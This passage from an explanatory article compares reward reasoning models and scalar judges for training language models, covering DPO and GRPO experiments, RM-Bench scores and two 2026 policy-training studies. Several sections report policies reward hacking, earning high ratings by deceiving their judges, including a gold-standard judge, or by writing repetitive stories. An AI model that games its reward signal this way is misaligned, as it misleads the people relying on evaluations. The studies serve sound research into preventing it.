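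In one example from Guo and colleagues, the query's notation could mean multiplication or exponentiation. In the abridged transcript, RRM-32B first writes that exponentiation is more probable, which favours the first answer. After more back and forth, it leans towards multiplication and picks the second. Guo and colleagues present this as more careful reasoning, but a reader could equally call it indecision.

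### Training another model on RRM's preferences

A judge's accuracy matters mainly because of what happens when another model learns from it. Guo and colleagues first tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs and needs no reward model while training runs. DPO treats the policy as its own reward model. As Lambert and colleagues set out, the implied reward for an answer is

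r = β log(π / π_ref) + a term shared by all answers to the query

π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a constant. The shared term cancels when the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers go into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The team took 80,000 queries with responses from the Tülu collection and had RRM-7B, RRM-32B and GPT-4o each choose the better responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each set of labels and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts from real users. A language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement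 between Arena-Hard's rankings of models and those of Chatbot Arena, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of individual verdicts.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

Most of the improvement appeared whichever of the three labellers was used. RRM-32B's labels gave the highest score, but its interval overlaps GPT-4o's, so their order could be due to chance. Still, matching GPT-4o is a useful result for a model that anyone can download, and RRM-7B matched it too. Qwen2.5-7B is the pretrained model, not the chat version, so some of the jump from 18.3 probably came from learning to write chat answers at all. RRM's training data also drew on Tülu 3, so it may have included many of these queries.

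In the second test, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO, using Elo ratings from RRM-32B's comparisons as the rewards. The queries came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions gathered from the web, and training used no reference answers. The 7B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training.

Both benchmarks have known answers, so these gains, unlike the Arena-Hard scores, do not depend on another language model's judgements. Accuracy also showed no sign of the late decline that Gao and colleagues found when a policy over-optimises against its reward model. But a 32B judge supervising a 7B policy on factual questions is a favourable case, and a longer run or more open-ended tasks could give different results.

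The gains have other possible sources. Guo and colleagues capped test answers at about 8,000 tokens, so a policy that learned only to finish sooner would have scored higher. The judge, RRM-32B, may also have seen some of the unlabelled queries before, because WebInstruct-verified was one source of its training pairs. If the two sets of questions overlapped, RRM-32B had already trained on right and wrong answers to some of them.

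The slides for *Reward Reasoning Model* add a comparison with a Skywork scalar model as the source of rewards and describe RRM's gains as "higher and more stable". This is the right comparison because RRM would replace a scalar model. But Skywork's 27B model had done little better than chance, or worse, at telling right answers from wrong ones in PPE's pairwise test, so the result doesn't show how RRM would compare with a stronger scalar model such as Athene-RM-70B.

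## Later benchmarks and tests in training, 2025 to 2026

After RRM's release, other groups tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that makes it harder to pick the right answer by its style. Each question has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, each written in plainer and more polished versions. In the hard condition, the wrong answer is the more polished one.

### Two scores for the same model

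Two papers introducing rival judges report RM-Bench scores for RRM-32B that differ by about 11 points. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced NVIDIA's judge BR-RM, reports 84.0. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the judge of the same name, reports 73.1.

| Score for RRM-32B from | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
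| Jiao and colleagues | 73.7 | 91.9 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 84.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 66.6 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 79.4 | 73.1 |

The gap has no confirmed explanation. Jiao and colleagues ran RRM-32B themselves, while Wang and colleagues say they took scores like this one either from the original papers or from their own tests. Their figures are 10% to 17% lower in every category. One guess is that the test cut off some of RRM's reasoning before it reached a verdict. Both groups report a score of 83.9 for the 32B version of RM-R1 built on distilled R1 reasoning, but both could have copied that number from its developers, so the match doesn't show that they used the same setup.

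The higher score is more plausible. That version of RM-R1 starts from the same model as RRM-32B and scored within half a point of it on RewardBench, so the two should have similar scores on RM-Bench. The lower score would also put RRM-32B well behind 3-billion-parameter models in the same table on safety judgments.

If the 84.0 score is right, RRM-32B handles misleading style far better than the scalar models of its time. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% in the easy condition to 76.3% in the hard one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model that had beaten it on RewardBench, fell from 91.8% to 44.8%, which is worse than guessing.

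### Scalar models with better data

Those scalar models may have been weak because of their training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained eight scalar models on a curated set of 26 million, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

People first checked labels with the help of search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, prompted with similar human-labelled examples. The team chose many of these pairs because they resembled ones that the current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. For the remaining pairs, the team used trained reward models to check the existing labels and sent doubtful pairs to language models.

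The best model trained on the curated set, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 92.8 on RM-Bench. In the hard condition it scored 86.5, ten points above RRM-32B, with a quarter of the parameters and no written reasoning. It averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the starting model, so quantity alone does not explain the result. The base model also mattered, since the same training on Qwen3-8B gave only 82.6 on RM-Bench, slightly below RRM-32B.

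Reasoning models kept an advantage on some difficult problems. On JudgeBench, the Llama-based model scored 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting and got every coding pair right. But reasoning models were much slower. Jiao and colleagues timed a 32B version of RM-R1 at 10.3 seconds per judgment and a 70B scalar model at 0.25 seconds on the same hardware.

### Where the reasoning goes

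Jiao and colleagues also argue that RRM's judgments cover too many criteria. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences in RRM-32B's judgments by topic and found that, on coding problems, only about a quarter of the tokens dealt with whether the code worked. BR-RM first picks up to three criteria and then rereads the answers using those criteria. Its 14B version beat RRM-32B by about five points on code, but the two models also differ in their base model and training data, so the narrower focus may not explain the improvement.

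Experiments with Mix-GRM, another judge, showed that the useful kind of reasoning depends on the task. A "fast-slow" reward model reasons only when needed. Both ideas fit RRM's results, in which written reasoning helped with maths and code but not with hard chat questions.

### Training policies against reasoning judges

Benchmarks test a judge on a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training changes its answers in response to the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the method that Gao and colleagues used for scalar models. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores.

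The answer-only judges learned to give the score directly. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then went through GRPO. The reward in GRPO was 1 − (squared error / 81), so a score off by 3 points still earned about 0.89. The team also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone.

They then used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On 1,000 new prompts, they compared scores from the judge used in training with those from gpt-oss-120b. The agreement figures below measure how well each judge matched gpt-oss-120b before policy training began, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

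| Judge | Agreement | What happened to the policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, distilled then GRPO | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled then GRPO | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, answer-only | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, answer-only, given rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

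A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict how well its policies did. The distilled 4B judge and the GRPO-only 8B judge had almost identical agreement, but only the 4B judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The answer-only judge with the highest agreement in the table had a rubric from gpt-oss-120b for every prompt, and its policies still failed.

Larger answer-only judges delayed the reward hacking and gave a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Even with distillation, policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) also declined, though less severely than those trained with its answer-only counterpart.

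The high ratings came from outputs that deceived the judges. By the usual definition, the policies trained with distilled judges were therefore also hacking their reward, and the gold-standard judge did not detect this. The experiment shows which judges led policies to score well with gpt-oss-120b, but not which would produce better answers for people. Distillation may have passed on gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why a policy that exploited the smaller judge could exploit the larger one too.

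Findings about the effect of reasoning length need the same caution. Liu and colleagues trained a separate 8B judge on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at each of three effort levels, which is a fairer test than capping one judge's reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed the most severe reward hacking. The medium-effort judge did better, and the high-effort judge produced the highest gold-standard scores on average. Because deception raised those scores, longer reasoning by the judge brought the policies closer to what gpt-oss-120b would rate highly but may not have made them more useful.

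The team also trained 8B judges that compare two answers, as RRM does. The reasoning version agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs and the answer-only version on 90.0%. In policy training, each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. As before, training with the answer-only judge led to reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high ratings by deceiving the gold-standard judge.

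Pairwise judging made training take roughly six times as long on the same hardware because it required round-robin comparisons. Runs with single-answer reasoning judges took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps, with half of the 64 GPUs reserved for the judge, so a pairwise run of the same length would take about a month.

### A different result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories and mostly found the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, treating the story with more votes as better, and used it as the gold-standard judge. This judge chose between stories without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

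The gold-standard judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to reproduce its verdicts directly. Thinking judges, which reason before answering, learned through GRPO with a reward for the right verdict. They were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

Raychev and colleagues trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing two new stories per prompt for the judge to compare. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out. The gold-standard judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

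In 7 of 8 settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
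| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, and repeating the training could give different results.

Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more of their gains, dropping by an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. With a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from about 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, but they moved in opposite directions, which matches the pattern Gao and colleagues had found.

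More training could make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate and produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. This was a single, shorter experiment, so it doesn't show how often higher accuracy comes with a worse policy.

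The advantage of answer-only judges also depends on the gold-standard judge. As a check, Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from two of the settings. The answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall. The Elo leads in the table would imply about 27 and 33 wins, so the advantage was much smaller, if any, under the second judge.

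Policies could also earn high ratings with repetitive writing. In answer-only training with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories written at the peak rating opened with the same line.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Reasoning judges performed better in the Meta and Yale study but usually worse in the creative-writing study. Differences in how the judges were trained explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues got high gold-standard scores only with judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and their GRPO-only judges failed much as the answer-only ones did. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO alone for all the thinking judges in their main comparison. Both studies therefore found that judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone worked poorly for training a policy.

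Distillation would not have been a simple fix in the creative-writing study, because the gold-standard judge wrote no reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues instead trained a 4B judge on reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B, and it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% with GRPO.

The choice of gold-standard judge may matter as much. Distilled reasoning judges did best in the study whose gold-standard judge was a reasoning model, and answer-only judges did best in the study whose gold-standard judge was also answer-only. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their answer-only judges may have shared preferences with the gold-standard judge that people might not share. Neither study had people rate the trained policies' outputs, so this remains unresolved.

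The task, training method and run length also differed. Judging a story involves taste, so step-by-step checking may help less than it does with general instructions, which can include factual questions and precise requirements. Liu and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on groups of eight answers, mostly using numerical scores, while the creative-writing policies learned through online DPO from only a winner and a loser in each pair. The creative-writing runs lasted about 460 steps, whereas the policies trained with the distilled judges improved fastest after 700 to 1,000. The steps are not equivalent across the two setups, but longer creative-writing runs might have changed the ranking.

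Wang and colleagues provide some further evidence that teaching judges with written explanations helps. They trained GRAM-R², without reinforcement learning, to reproduce explanations of why one answer was better, and then used it to train a policy with PPO. The policy's score from a separate reference model kept rising, whereas with their other reward models that score declined early. They had also trained GRAM-R² on 1.5 million additional examples, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

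Both policy-training studies found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted its value in training. A fixed test counts every mistake equally, but a policy can learn to produce more of the answers that trigger one kind of mistake. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can therefore do more harm if those mistakes are easier to exploit.

Neither study tested RRM. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses GRPO with no examples of judging to imitate, a recipe similar to the one that did poorly in both studies. But RRM's labels came from several sources, including checks against known answers, whereas each study trained its judges to match a single model. The largest judges in either study's main policy-training runs also had only 14B parameters, less than half as many as RRM-32B, and larger judges generally produced better policies in the creative-writing study.
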